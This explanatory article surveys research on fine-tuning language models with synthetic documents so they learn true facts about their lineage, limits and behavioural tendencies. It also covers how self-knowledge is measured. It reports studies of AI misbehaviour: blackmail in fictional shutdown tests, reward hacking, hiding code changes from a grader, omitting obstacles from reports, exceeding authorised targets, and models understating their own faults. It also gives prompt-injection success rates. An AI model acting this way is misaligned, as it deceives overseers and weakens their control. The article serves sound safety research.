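# Teaching a language model accurate facts about itself by fine-tuning on synthetic documents

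## Where a model's beliefs about itself come from

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is further training of a language model, by next-word prediction, on documents that a language model has written to convey chosen facts. Researchers have mostly used it to plant invented facts in experimental models. A developer could also use it to teach a model true facts about itself, such as who built it, what it does badly, and which faults turned up in testing. Language models already have beliefs about themselves, in the sense that they answer and act as though certain claims were true. Many of these beliefs are wrong, and the term "self-knowledge" refers only to the true ones.

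### One loss, several kinds of text

Every large language model begins with pretraining. The developer collects hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) from web pages, books and code, and adjusts a neural network until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. Training drives down the average

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

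where $x_1,\dots,x_T$ are the tokens of a training text, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave to the token that in fact came next. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum; one given 0.001 adds about 6.9. Truth appears nowhere in the formula, and neither does the model. As Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, point out, the objective is to predict human documents, not to make accurate statements about the thing doing the predicting.

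Midtraining applies the same loss to a smaller, chosen set of documents, after general pretraining and before the model learns to act as a chat assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained its models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better and longer text. Chat fine-tuning applies the loss to example conversations, usually counting only the assistant's side. Later stages such as reinforcement learning have other objectives and reward whole answers. SDF keeps the same loss and changes only the text. A developer can run it on a finished assistant or during midtraining, as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) does.

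The stages of training contribute very unequally to what a model says about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced this in two model families, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The stock phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training data. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a later web corpus close to the one behind OLMo 2, and about 2,660 times per billion in the conversations used for OLMo 2's chat fine-tuning. The share of OLMo 2's continuations written in the first person of an AI also rose, from 1.8 percent before chat fine-tuning to 31 percent after. Before chat fine-tuning, 74 percent of the model's first-person AI statements came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. The model had learned to depict such a speaker during four trillion tokens of pretraining, and 0.65 billion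 tokens of conversation then made that speaker its default.

The model's default of speaking as an AI is easily disrupted, though. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak, first-person AI statements from the finished model fell from 33.8 to 5.2 percent. Asked for a diary entry as itself, the same model described a human day in 24 of 25 cases. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the questions concerned inner experience rather than history or ability, so the figures should not be applied to commercial systems. Those systems are more likely to share the general pattern, in which chat fine-tuning establishes who is speaking and supplies some stock sentences, while the model learns most facts earlier, from documents. Berglund and colleagues also doubt that a model acquires much new knowledge during chat fine-tuning.

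### What there is to know

A model's lineage covers who made it, which models came before it and how its developer trained it. Mistakes about lineage are easy to spot. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) collected early examples. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and referred a user to an OpenAI page for technical details. Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. More recent models still make such mistakes. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, asked sixteen of them about their identity indirectly, through stories, puzzles and images. Some claimed a false identity in most conversations and others almost never did. The prompts were designed to provoke errors, so the rates are weak evidence of how often these mistakes occur in ordinary use. Newer versions within a model family did better, which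 suggests that developers can correct such beliefs when they try.

Limits of ability are a different sort of fact. They include whether the model can open a link, which languages it handles badly, and how long a task it can complete. *KnowRL* (2025) observes that models are inconsistent about the limits of their own knowledge. Some limits depend on the product, not the weights. The same model can search the web in one application but not in another, so no fixed document will be right about both.

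A behavioural tendency is how often a model does something in a given kind of situation, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own tendencies across nine evaluations and compared the predictions with measured behaviour. The correlation was +0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 means no relation. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched the measured behaviour somewhat better, at +0.16. The paper's explanation is that models have learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for tracking its own conduct.

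A model can also know facts about a named model without knowing that it is that model. A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, defines self-knowledge as knowing such facts and treats "self-location" separately. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the gap with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in the newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication but does not act on it. Something similar happened when Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained versions of Anthropic's assistant Claude on documents about its intended character. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Documents that refer to a model by name may therefore teach it more about the named model than about itself.

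### Why scraped text falls short

The most obvious difficulty is that a developer gathers pretraining text before the model exists, and nobody can describe a model's faults until someone has tested it. Kutasov and colleagues mention an example. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes resort to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they faced shutdown, and published a study of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had both finished pretraining by then, so neither could have learned from its pretraining text about the published test or the failing it exposed in their model family.

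Most of the web's text about AI concerns other systems, and Berglund and colleagues note that claims about any particular system may be "out-of-date, mistaken, or dishonest". They tested whether a model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. In the training data, two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots, and for 40 of these the data also contained evidence of which outlet was right. On the remaining 20, the model recalled the more reliable outlet's version at least 92 percent of the time, provided that outlet had been right in at least three quarters of the checkable cases. This result gives some support for relying on scraped text, but it depends on plentiful corroborating evidence, which does not exist for a model that has not yet been released.

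A developer may also have removed the relevant text on purpose, because models may imitate descriptions of AI misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues pretrained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data. On questions about high-stakes situations, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. But such a broad filter also removes serious accounts of model failures along with science fiction. It is unsettled whether the benefit is worth that loss, because the effects may not generalize. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used the same group's synthetic documents on a stronger model and found that the effects mostly faded on tests unlike the training text.

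### Four ways to supply the facts

Relying on scraped text to teach a model about itself takes no effort, but the developer gives up control over what the model learns. The model learns whatever others wrote about its predecessors and competitors, in whatever proportion they wrote it.

The system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, is quick to write and easy to correct. But it takes up room in every conversation, and a company building on the model may replace it. Beliefs supplied this way also seem shallower. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) trained models to accept false facts stated in their prompts, but found that these beliefs still gave way under repeated challenge more readily than beliefs taught by SDF. True facts in a prompt might hold up better.

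Letting the model look the facts up keeps them current and open to inspection. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that retrieval in general leaves the knowledge outside the model, and that the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) limits how much of it the model can use. The case for looking facts up is fairly strong for behavioural tendencies. Showing models their own measured record raised the correlation in Blandfort and Pawar's tests from +0.04 to +0.19. A different model reading the same record reached +0.28, so the useful information was in the record. But the record helps only if the model consults it, and the model may not do so when the subject comes up indirectly in the middle of a task.

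Training on written documents puts facts into the weights, so the model can use them without being given them in a prompt or looking them up. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught factual content better than the same material recast as chat. Training has greater drawbacks than prompting or search, however. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used 92 million tokens for one set of claims and 150 million for another, and saw some loss of general capability. Facts in the weights can also go out of date and stay that way until the next training run, and documents that describe a behaviour can change how the model behaves. The knowledge can be durable. In one of Baines and colleagues' experiments, a little contrary fine-tuning reversed a model's behaviour but left its knowledge of the rules it had read about much the same.

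Developers can easily combine these routes, and should probably put stable facts about the model's history in documents and the current list of tools in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on self-prediction tasks, as in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), is different because it trains the model to predict itself rather than teaching it a set of facts.

### How the document method arose

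The method grew out of experiments on out-of-context learning, in which a model uses facts from its training that the prompt never mentions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then tested whether the model would answer in German when prompted as Pangolin. When they trained on 300 copies of a single sentence per chatbot, the model succeeded at most 6 percent of the time, against 2 percent for a model without the fine-tuning, a difference they attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases it reached 17 percent, and the method has used varied wording ever since. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues used synthetic documents to give a model fictional facts about its own training, and the model used those facts to reason about how to behave. Early in 2025 Hu and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents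 claiming that Claude does, or does not, engage in reward hacking (scoring well on a task's measure while defeating the task's purpose). In April 2025 Wang and colleagues presented synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) as a general way to change a model's beliefs, with a set of tests for whether the change had worked, and most later studies build on their procedure.

### The experiment nobody has published

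As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public experiment that trains a model on a full, accurate record of its own lineage and faults. The closest is part of Blandfort and Pawar's study, which fine-tuned four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict their own behaviour on the kind of question they had trained on, but this ability did not transfer broadly to other kinds. The training also changed their behaviour, so the tuned models' descriptions of themselves partly matched their earlier versions instead. Any document that quotes rates of behaviour risks the same problem. Facts about lineage mostly avoid it, because further training does not change them.

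The case for teaching a model true facts about itself therefore relies on three bodies of related evidence. The largest concerns implanted facts, most of them false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found that SDF often, but not always, produces genuine belief. True facts should be easier to teach, because a false fact usually has to displace something the model already knows. However, few of the implanted facts required the model to recognise that they were about itself.

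Models have also been trained on documents about their intended character. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on discussions of the specification they were meant to follow. Anthropic researcher Amanda Askell confirmed in December 2025 that the company had trained Claude on a document about the model's character (Willison, 2025). This evidence concerns the model itself, but such documents describe what a developer hopes the model will be, and they succeed if training makes the description true. A document about a model's faults has to inform the model without making those faults worse.

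Records of a model's own behaviour come closest in content because they are both true and about the model. There is also less evidence for them than for the other two, and most of it so far comes from those four fine-tuned models.

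## Measuring what a model already knows about itself

A developer who plans to teach a model about itself first has to find out what the model already believes. If the model names its maker correctly after training on documents, it may have learned this from them or known it already, and only the same test run before training can distinguish the two. A baseline also shows which facts are worth writing documents about, since the model will already know some of them. The evidence on baselines is more relevant here than the work on implanted facts because it concerns true facts about the models tested. However, none of those models had been trained on documents about themselves, so the evidence doesn't show how much such training would change their answers.

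### Facts with a right answer

For most lineage facts, the developer's records contain the answer, so a tester can mark each reply right or wrong. Krishna and Jain did this in their identity test, using twelve prompts that each hid one of three questions inside other material. The questions were which model this is, which company developed it, and which country that company comes from. They used each prompt to start ten separate conversations, with up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions if the model avoided the question. A judge model then sorted every conversation into one of four classes: the correct identity, a wrong identity claimed in the first person, a wrong identity offered as a guess or in a role, or no identity at all.

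The main score is the share of conversations in which the model claimed a false identity without hedging. It ranged from 0 to 82 percent across the sixteen models, and the worst model reached 96 percent when hedged claims were included. Kimi fell from 61 percent in version K2.5 to 11 percent in K2.6, and Qwen fell from 74 percent in 3.5-Plus to 14 percent in 3.6-Plus. A developer who uses this score as a baseline for document training also needs the share of correct answers, because a model that evades every question scores the same zero as one that answers every question correctly.

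A model can also answer correctly by luck. One that always says OpenAI made it will be right if OpenAI did. Questions about facts that are harder to guess, such as the name of a predecessor or the order of the training stages, give better evidence of what it knows. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* sorts identity confusion into types, and its list can serve as a checklist for writing such questions. A model may get its own name wrong, claim another model's abilities, claim ties to an unrelated company, or send users to another product's documentation.

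Some lineage facts, such as the training cutoff, have more than one defensible answer. The training cutoff is the date after which a model has learned little or nothing about the world. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates it from a model's performance on time-sensitive questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the estimate was September 2023. OpenAI declares July 2024, and the model's own answer was September 2021. The model was wrong by either standard, but it is less clear which of the other two dates is right, because OpenAI may have included some text from 2024 but too little for the model to learn about that period reliably.

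*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) also compares what a model knows with what it claims to know. It places the actual cutoff at the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and the model's accuracy on events from 2015 to 2020. If a model scored 90 percent on those older events and guessing would give 25 percent, the threshold would be 57.5 percent. A parallel estimate uses how often the model says it knows a fact. If this estimate is later than the actual cutoff, the model overestimates how far its knowledge extends, whatever cutoff date it gives when asked.

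### Turning tendencies into predictions

Behavioural tendencies need a different kind of test, because the right answer has to be measured and varies with the situation. Blandfort and Pawar therefore score each model on how well it predicts the measured rates of its own behaviour.

They split each evaluation into conditions, which are situations specific enough to have a rate of their own. A prediction method supplies one predicted rate for each condition. If $y_i$ is the measured rate in condition $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted one, the main score is the Pearson correlation

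$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages over conditions. A high score means that the method can tell which situations bring the behaviour out, even if all its numbers are too low. To catch errors of level they also compute the signed bias, the average of $\hat{y}_i - y_i$, which is negative when a model understates how often it does something.

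Three of the nine evaluations use questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 academic subjects. One measures accuracy. Another measures sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. The third tests reward hacking by showing how many points each option earns and giving the most points to an option the model believes is wrong. Of the other six evaluations, four cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, using a forbidden tool under pressure, and blackmail and similar acts in fictional scenarios. The last two test whether a simulated airline agent breaks company policy and whether it passes the customer to a human.

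The pool has twelve entries: six small or mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with step-by-step reasoning on and once with it off. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompt wordings on one set of conditions and scored them once on another. Before that scoring, they recorded thirteen predictions. Nine were correct, one was partly correct, and three were wrong.

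### A worked example

In the sycophancy test, for example, Llama-3.3-70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, answers 20 questions in each subject. After each answer, the user insists that a different option is right. The measured sycophancy rate for each subject is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

In a separate conversation, the model reads a short description of this situation and estimates in how many cases out of 100 it would change its answer. Llama estimated 0 for every subject. A constant prediction doesn't rank the subjects, so its correlation is undefined, and the study counts it as zero in its averages. When Llama saw the actual questions and objections and predicted its own response to each, its score rose to +0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates predicted where Llama would give in better than either of Llama's own predictions, with a score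 of +0.37.

### What the models knew

The same pattern held across the whole study. The table gives Blandfort and Pawar's average correlations over all usable pairs of model and evaluation.

| Information available | Source and subject of the prediction | Average $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
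| Two descriptions, choose the likelier | The model, about itself | +0.22 |
| The model's measured rates elsewhere | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates elsewhere | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
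| Other models' measured behaviour | Simple average, no questions to any model | +0.53 |

Predictions improved with more information, but even when models saw the exact items, the typical prediction reached only about 27 percent of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Asking a model about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking it about itself, and averaging other models' answers about themselves worked better still.

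Other studies using different methods suggest the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own verbosity with the number of words they produced and found a correlation of 0.12. With only 25 models, the uncertainty range is wide (−0.23 to +0.47), so this result alone is weak evidence. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared survey-style self-ratings with choices in concrete situations, separately for each model. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits a higher self-rating was associated with less of the behaviour.

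Blandfort and Pawar found no clear evidence that larger models describe themselves more accurately. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, frontier models' self-descriptions scored 0.02 higher than those of small models, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, general ability and accuracy about oneself had a correlation of +0.48, which could easily be chance in so small a pool but could also reflect a real trend. Where step-by-step reasoning improved a model's predictions about itself, it also improved that model's predictions about AI agents in general.

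### Why each control is there

A low correlation may only mean that the measurements are poor. If a model's true rate is 30 percent, a measurement based on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor would not correlate perfectly with the measurements. Blandfort and Pawar calculate the highest correlation such a predictor could reach for each pair of model and evaluation, and call it the noise ceiling. They leave out pairs whose ceiling falls below about 0.71, where error outweighs signal.

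A high correlation can mislead in the opposite direction, because models behave alike. Most find the same exam subjects hard, so any of them could predict another's results by describing a typical model. To estimate how much is particular to one model, the study takes the correlation $r_{\text{pool}}$ between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, divides it by the noise ceiling $c$, and computes

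$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

The result is about 0.04 for exam accuracy, which leaves almost nothing for self-knowledge to explain, and about 0.97 for policy violations by the airline agent. A model's failure to predict its own behavior is therefore much stronger evidence of missing self-knowledge on the airline test than on the exam.

The question about "capable AI agents in general" gives the model the same information but doesn't ask about the model itself. If the model had self-knowledge, its answers should be more accurate when the question is about itself, but they were not. A second check scores each model's predictions against every other model's behaviour. When the models could see the exact items, their predictions matched their own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25. This very small difference of 0.02 is the study's most direct estimate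 of self-knowledge.

There is some evidence of self-knowledge beyond this. Models' item-by-item predictions still added a little information after controlling for the other models' average behaviour (a partial correlation of +0.12), mainly on demographic bias and sycophancy. But this could come from reading the items well in ways the other models do not. In a related test, models predicted how other models, identified by name, would do on exam questions. Their predictions matched their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). When a model reads a question, it partly works out its own answer, and that answer affects its prediction about any model. This is a kind of access to itself, but it is different from being able to describe its own habits.

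Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether awkward questioning caused the result. The models gave stable answers when asked repeatedly, with reliabilities between 0.8 and 0.95, so random answering cannot explain the result. They also tried survey techniques that let respondents admit something indirectly, but these recovered no general signal. One slangy prompt, which added that models do this all the time, raised one model's score on the forbidden-tool test to +0.47, but it failed on the others.

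A test of document training should copy most of this design. The developer should ask the trained and untrained versions the same questions, both about "you" and about AI agents in general, using situations that the documents do not mention. If both kinds of answer improve equally, the documents have probably taught the model about AI systems in general. The trained model's predictions should also fit its own behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of its predecessors, which are probably the models most similar to it. Training a second copy on similar documents about a different model would show how much of the gain comes from any text of this sort. The developer also has to measure behaviour again after training, because in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour changed that behaviour.

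### The flattering shift

Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general consistently made their answers more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The difference shrank to 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is to their credit, models gave themselves higher rates than AI agents in general, so they were not simply giving lower numbers about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it carries less weight than the outcomes they fixed in advance. They had, however, correctly predicted that models would understate their rates overall.

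The shift seems to grow as a question sounds more incriminating. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read only a general description of the reward-hacking test, it estimated its own rate of reward hacking at 75 percent on average. The estimate fell to zero when the description stated that the behaviour meant picking a wrong answer for points. This matters for documents about faults because they must name the fault somehow. A developer who tests such documents with one blunt question may measure the model's tendency to deny the fault instead of what it has learned.

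Part of the difference seems to come from how models interpret the question. When only the subject of the final question changed, 72 percent of answers about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent of answers about a typical assistant. When asked about themselves, models tended to state a policy, such as saying they would not do it, whereas the same models estimated a frequency for assistants in general. A developer can reduce the problem by asking both questions and by using forced choices between two situations, which don't require the model to admit to a particular rate. Rewording the questions will not remove the developer's own incentive to flatter its model.

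### How far these results reach

All nine evaluations use public material, which models may have seen in training. Blandfort and Pawar argue that familiarity should make prediction easier and so strengthens their negative result. That seems right for questions about the test items, but a model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, and the study cannot detect this. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing harmful in any of the 24 blackmail-type conditions, either because they are safe in such situations or because they recognised the test. In both cases, their rates do not vary, so these conditions cannot show whether the models can predict variation in their own behaviour.

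The estimates also depend on which models are in the pool. A pool of close relatives would predict each member better, so less of each model's behavior would count as particular to it. Some correlations rest on few data points, as few as seven conditions for the airline tests, so the averages are more reliable than any single correlation. Developers can still use the broad finding that a model's unaided account of its tendencies is poor evidence of what it does. Documents that gave the model accurate rates could improve that account considerably.

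### Predicting particular responses

A model might know little about its general habits and still be able to predict how it would respond to a particular prompt. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* tests this ability with nine tasks. In four of them, the model predicts whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, how likely the edit is to do so, which of three edits would have the most effect, or which part of the prompt matters most. In another four, it predicts its full output, estimates its chance of being correct, recalls how confident it was, or estimates how often a feature such as a loop will appear in its code. In the last task, it writes an edit that it expects to change its answer.

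One example starts with a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 623. The edited version adds a false remark that one of the weights in the problem was recorded as a pound lower. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Both had predicted that the remark would make no difference.

The benchmark adjusts each raw score by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that uses only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour. This matters because a model whose answer changes in 5 percent of cases would be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting no change. After the subtraction, a score of zero means the model did no better than the dummy, and the maximum is 1. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models, averaged +0.147.

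The study then used reinforcement learning to reward three open models for accurate predictions about themselves. Each model was trained on examples built from its own behaviour on roughly 100 public datasets, none of which appeared in the benchmark. All three improved, as the first two columns of figures show.

| Model | All nine tasks, before | All nine tasks, after | Seven tasks, before | Seven tasks, after | Share of raw gain from better predictions |
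|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 38% |

The overall averages overstate the models' skill because they include two tasks, predicting a full output and writing an effective edit, that have no meaningful dummy predictor. The benchmark sets the baseline for these tasks at zero and so counts their whole raw score as skill. The seven-task columns average the paper's per-task results without those two. On that measure, all three models began below the dummy predictor and ended level with it. Much of the raw gain for Llama and GPT-OSS also came from more of their answers being in a format the scoring program could read. Before-and-after tests of document training face the same risk and should report how many answers were readable.

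The training taught the models little about themselves that another model could not learn. When Qwen and Llama each predicted how likely an edit was to change an answer, Qwen could be more accurate than Llama even about Llama's own behaviour. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted its own behaviour better than the other did (0.129 against 0.067 for Qwen's behaviour, and 0.125 against 0.085 for GPT-OSS's), so a model's advantage in predicting itself appears only in some pairs. Skill at this kind of prediction also need not carry over to general tendencies, since Blandfort and Pawar found that training models to predict single responses hardly changed how well they described their habits.

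Matching the dummy predictor would be useful, because the dummy is given the model's true averages, while the model has to learn them. A document that states measured rates could teach it those averages. To do better than the dummy, the model would have to identify the prompts on which it departs from its averages, and a document could cover only a few of those.

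## Deciding what the documents should say

Once a developer knows what a model wrongly believes about itself, someone has to write a fact sheet stating what it should believe instead. A language model then generates all the synthetic documents from this fact sheet, which research papers call a "universe context". An imprecise phrase in the fact sheet can end up in every document, and because the thousands of documents agree with one another, the model being trained can't detect the error by comparing them.

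Experiments on implanted facts show that models can learn what a fact sheet contains. But the researchers mostly invented those facts, so they didn't need them to be accurate. The best guide to accuracy is what developers and outside testers have published about real models, including cases where that material could mislead. No published experiment appears to have compared fact sheets written to different standards, so the case for any particular standard rests on practical reasoning rather than training results.

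### What each entry needs

A useful entry records the claim, the model version it concerns, the date, the measurement behind it, the uncertainty, and whether the developer has fixed the fault.

The version matters because names within a model family are easy to mix up. OpenAI sold a model called GPT-6.1 Sol but cancelled the release of the more powerful GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, so a claim about "GPT-6.1" could concern a public product or a model that never came out. The setting also matters because scores can differ between settings. Anthropic (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 86.2 percent for political even-handedness when developers use it directly, and 95.7 percent on claude.ai, where a system prompt applies. Both figures are from its Transparency Hub, which summarises its system cards.

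Figures in the documents need dates because published figures change. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that the hallucination rate listed for the model had changed from 4.2 to 2 percent within a few hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Anyone who had copied the page before the change would have had the old numbers and no sign that they were out of date.

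Naming the measurement also prevents false comparisons. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59 percent on its test. Without the names of the tests, a reader might conclude that OpenAI's models had become thirty times worse in two months. Tests also change while keeping their names. Artificial Analysis explains in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* that most models' scores fell when it removed questions that had become too easy, although the models hadn't changed.

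A reported rate of zero needs particular care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, which GPT-6 Astra did in 0 percent of cases. If a model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

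$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Even if a model has no failures in a hundred trials, its true failure rate could be about 3 percent, so the entry should give the number of trials. This estimate accounts only for chance within the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

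Some published scores do not measure how often a behaviour occurs. For example, Anthropic scores its models on eight kinds of misleading behaviour, even in sessions where the behaviour is unlikely to come up, and advises using the scores mainly to compare models. An entry that reported such a score as the percentage of conversations in which a model misleads users would be false, even if it copied the number correctly.

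### Intended, measured and preferred

A developer can describe what it wants a model to be, what tests have shown the model does, or what the model has said it prefers. These descriptions often look alike, but different things make them true.

| Form of statement | Example | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Anthropic wants Claude to be honest. | The developer has this aim. |
| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 5.5 admitted hidden code changes in 96.2 percent of cases in one test. | The test gave this result. |
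| Preference | Asked in an interview, the model said it would rather report a failure than conceal it. (Invented) | The model gave this answer. |

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. In the preface, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and directs readers to its system cards for the differences. The preface is not part of the official constitution, but Anthropic also writes in the main text that some aspects of Claude's character and conduct will likely not fit the vision it describes.

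A fact sheet can include Anthropic's aims as long as it attributes them to Anthropic. "Anthropic wants Claude to predict its own behaviour accurately" is true, because the constitution lists this among the behaviours the company hopes for. Shortening it to "Claude predicts its own behaviour accurately" would turn it into an empirical claim that Blandfort and Pawar's tests, which included Claude Sonnet 5, don't support. The shorter version could also strengthen models' habit of stating a policy when asked how often they do something.

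System cards are the main published source of measurements, though the developer usually runs the tests and writes the report. They also need close reading. For the 96.2 percent in the table, Anthropic took records of training sessions in which Claude had already hidden code changes from an automated grader, then asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the work. The figure is how often the model admitted such changes, but a reader could easily mistake it for how often the model avoids making them.

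A short summary such as "more honest than its predecessor" can also hide a mixed result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight kinds of misleading behaviour, but it gave in more often on MASK, a public test of whether a model under pressure will say something it believes is false.

Claims about a model's preferences come from asking it. Anthropic has committed to interviewing models when it retires them and to recording any preferences they have about future models. A transcript shows what the model answered, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would answer if questioned differently, and weaker still of how it acts. The constitution mentions uncertainty about whether Claude's introspective reports reflect what is happening inside it. The safest entry records who asked, when, in what words, and what the model replied. It should also name the model,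 since a successor may answer differently.

### What a predecessor's fault shows

A developer who trains on documents during midtraining has to write them before anyone can test the finished model. Most documents about faults will therefore describe earlier models, and faults often change between versions. In one test, attackers tried to hijack models with instructions hidden in outside content. They succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 percent against Claude Haiku 5.5. A document teaching Haiku 5.5 that it was as vulnerable as Haiku 4.5 would have been badly wrong.

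Assuming that the newer model no longer has the problem would be just as risky. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that on a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it sometimes continued with projects without asking for permission. An entry saying that OpenAI had fixed the problem in GPT-6 Astra would have matched the first test's results but given a misleading picture of the model family.

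How much we can infer from a predecessor's fault depends on what the two models share. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base and train it further for later versions. A model built this way would inherit more from GPT-6.1 Astra than one trained from scratch. The average behaviour of other models can also be a starting estimate, but Blandfort and Pawar's airline test suggests that this estimate will be poor for some behaviours.

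The documents should therefore name the predecessor, give its result, and state that nobody has tested the new model. They should also include a provisional expectation, such as "the new model probably shares this fault until tests show otherwise", because "the new model may or may not share this fault" doesn't indicate which is more likely. The developer should choose between "probably" and "possibly" based on how much the models share and what has changed in training.

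### A worked example

Suppose that OpenAI is preparing a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra called Astra Next. The successor and its training are fictional, but the results for GPT-6.2 Astra are real. Three entries might look like this:

| Field | Lineage | Limitation | Past failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra Next is the successor to GPT-6.2 Astra and shares its base model | GPT-6.2 Astra often gave a wrong answer when it did not know the right one | GPT-6.2 Astra often left obstacles out of its reports |
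| Version | Astra Next | GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Date | Date of the training record | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Measurement | None; OpenAI's training records | 59 percent on AA-Omniscience v1.1 | More omissions than GPT-6 Astra in two OpenAI tests |
| Uncertainty | Very low | One benchmark and one effort setting; Astra Next untested | Test tasks only; cause unknown; Astra Next untested |
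| Fixed? | Does not apply | Unknown | Reduced in one product |

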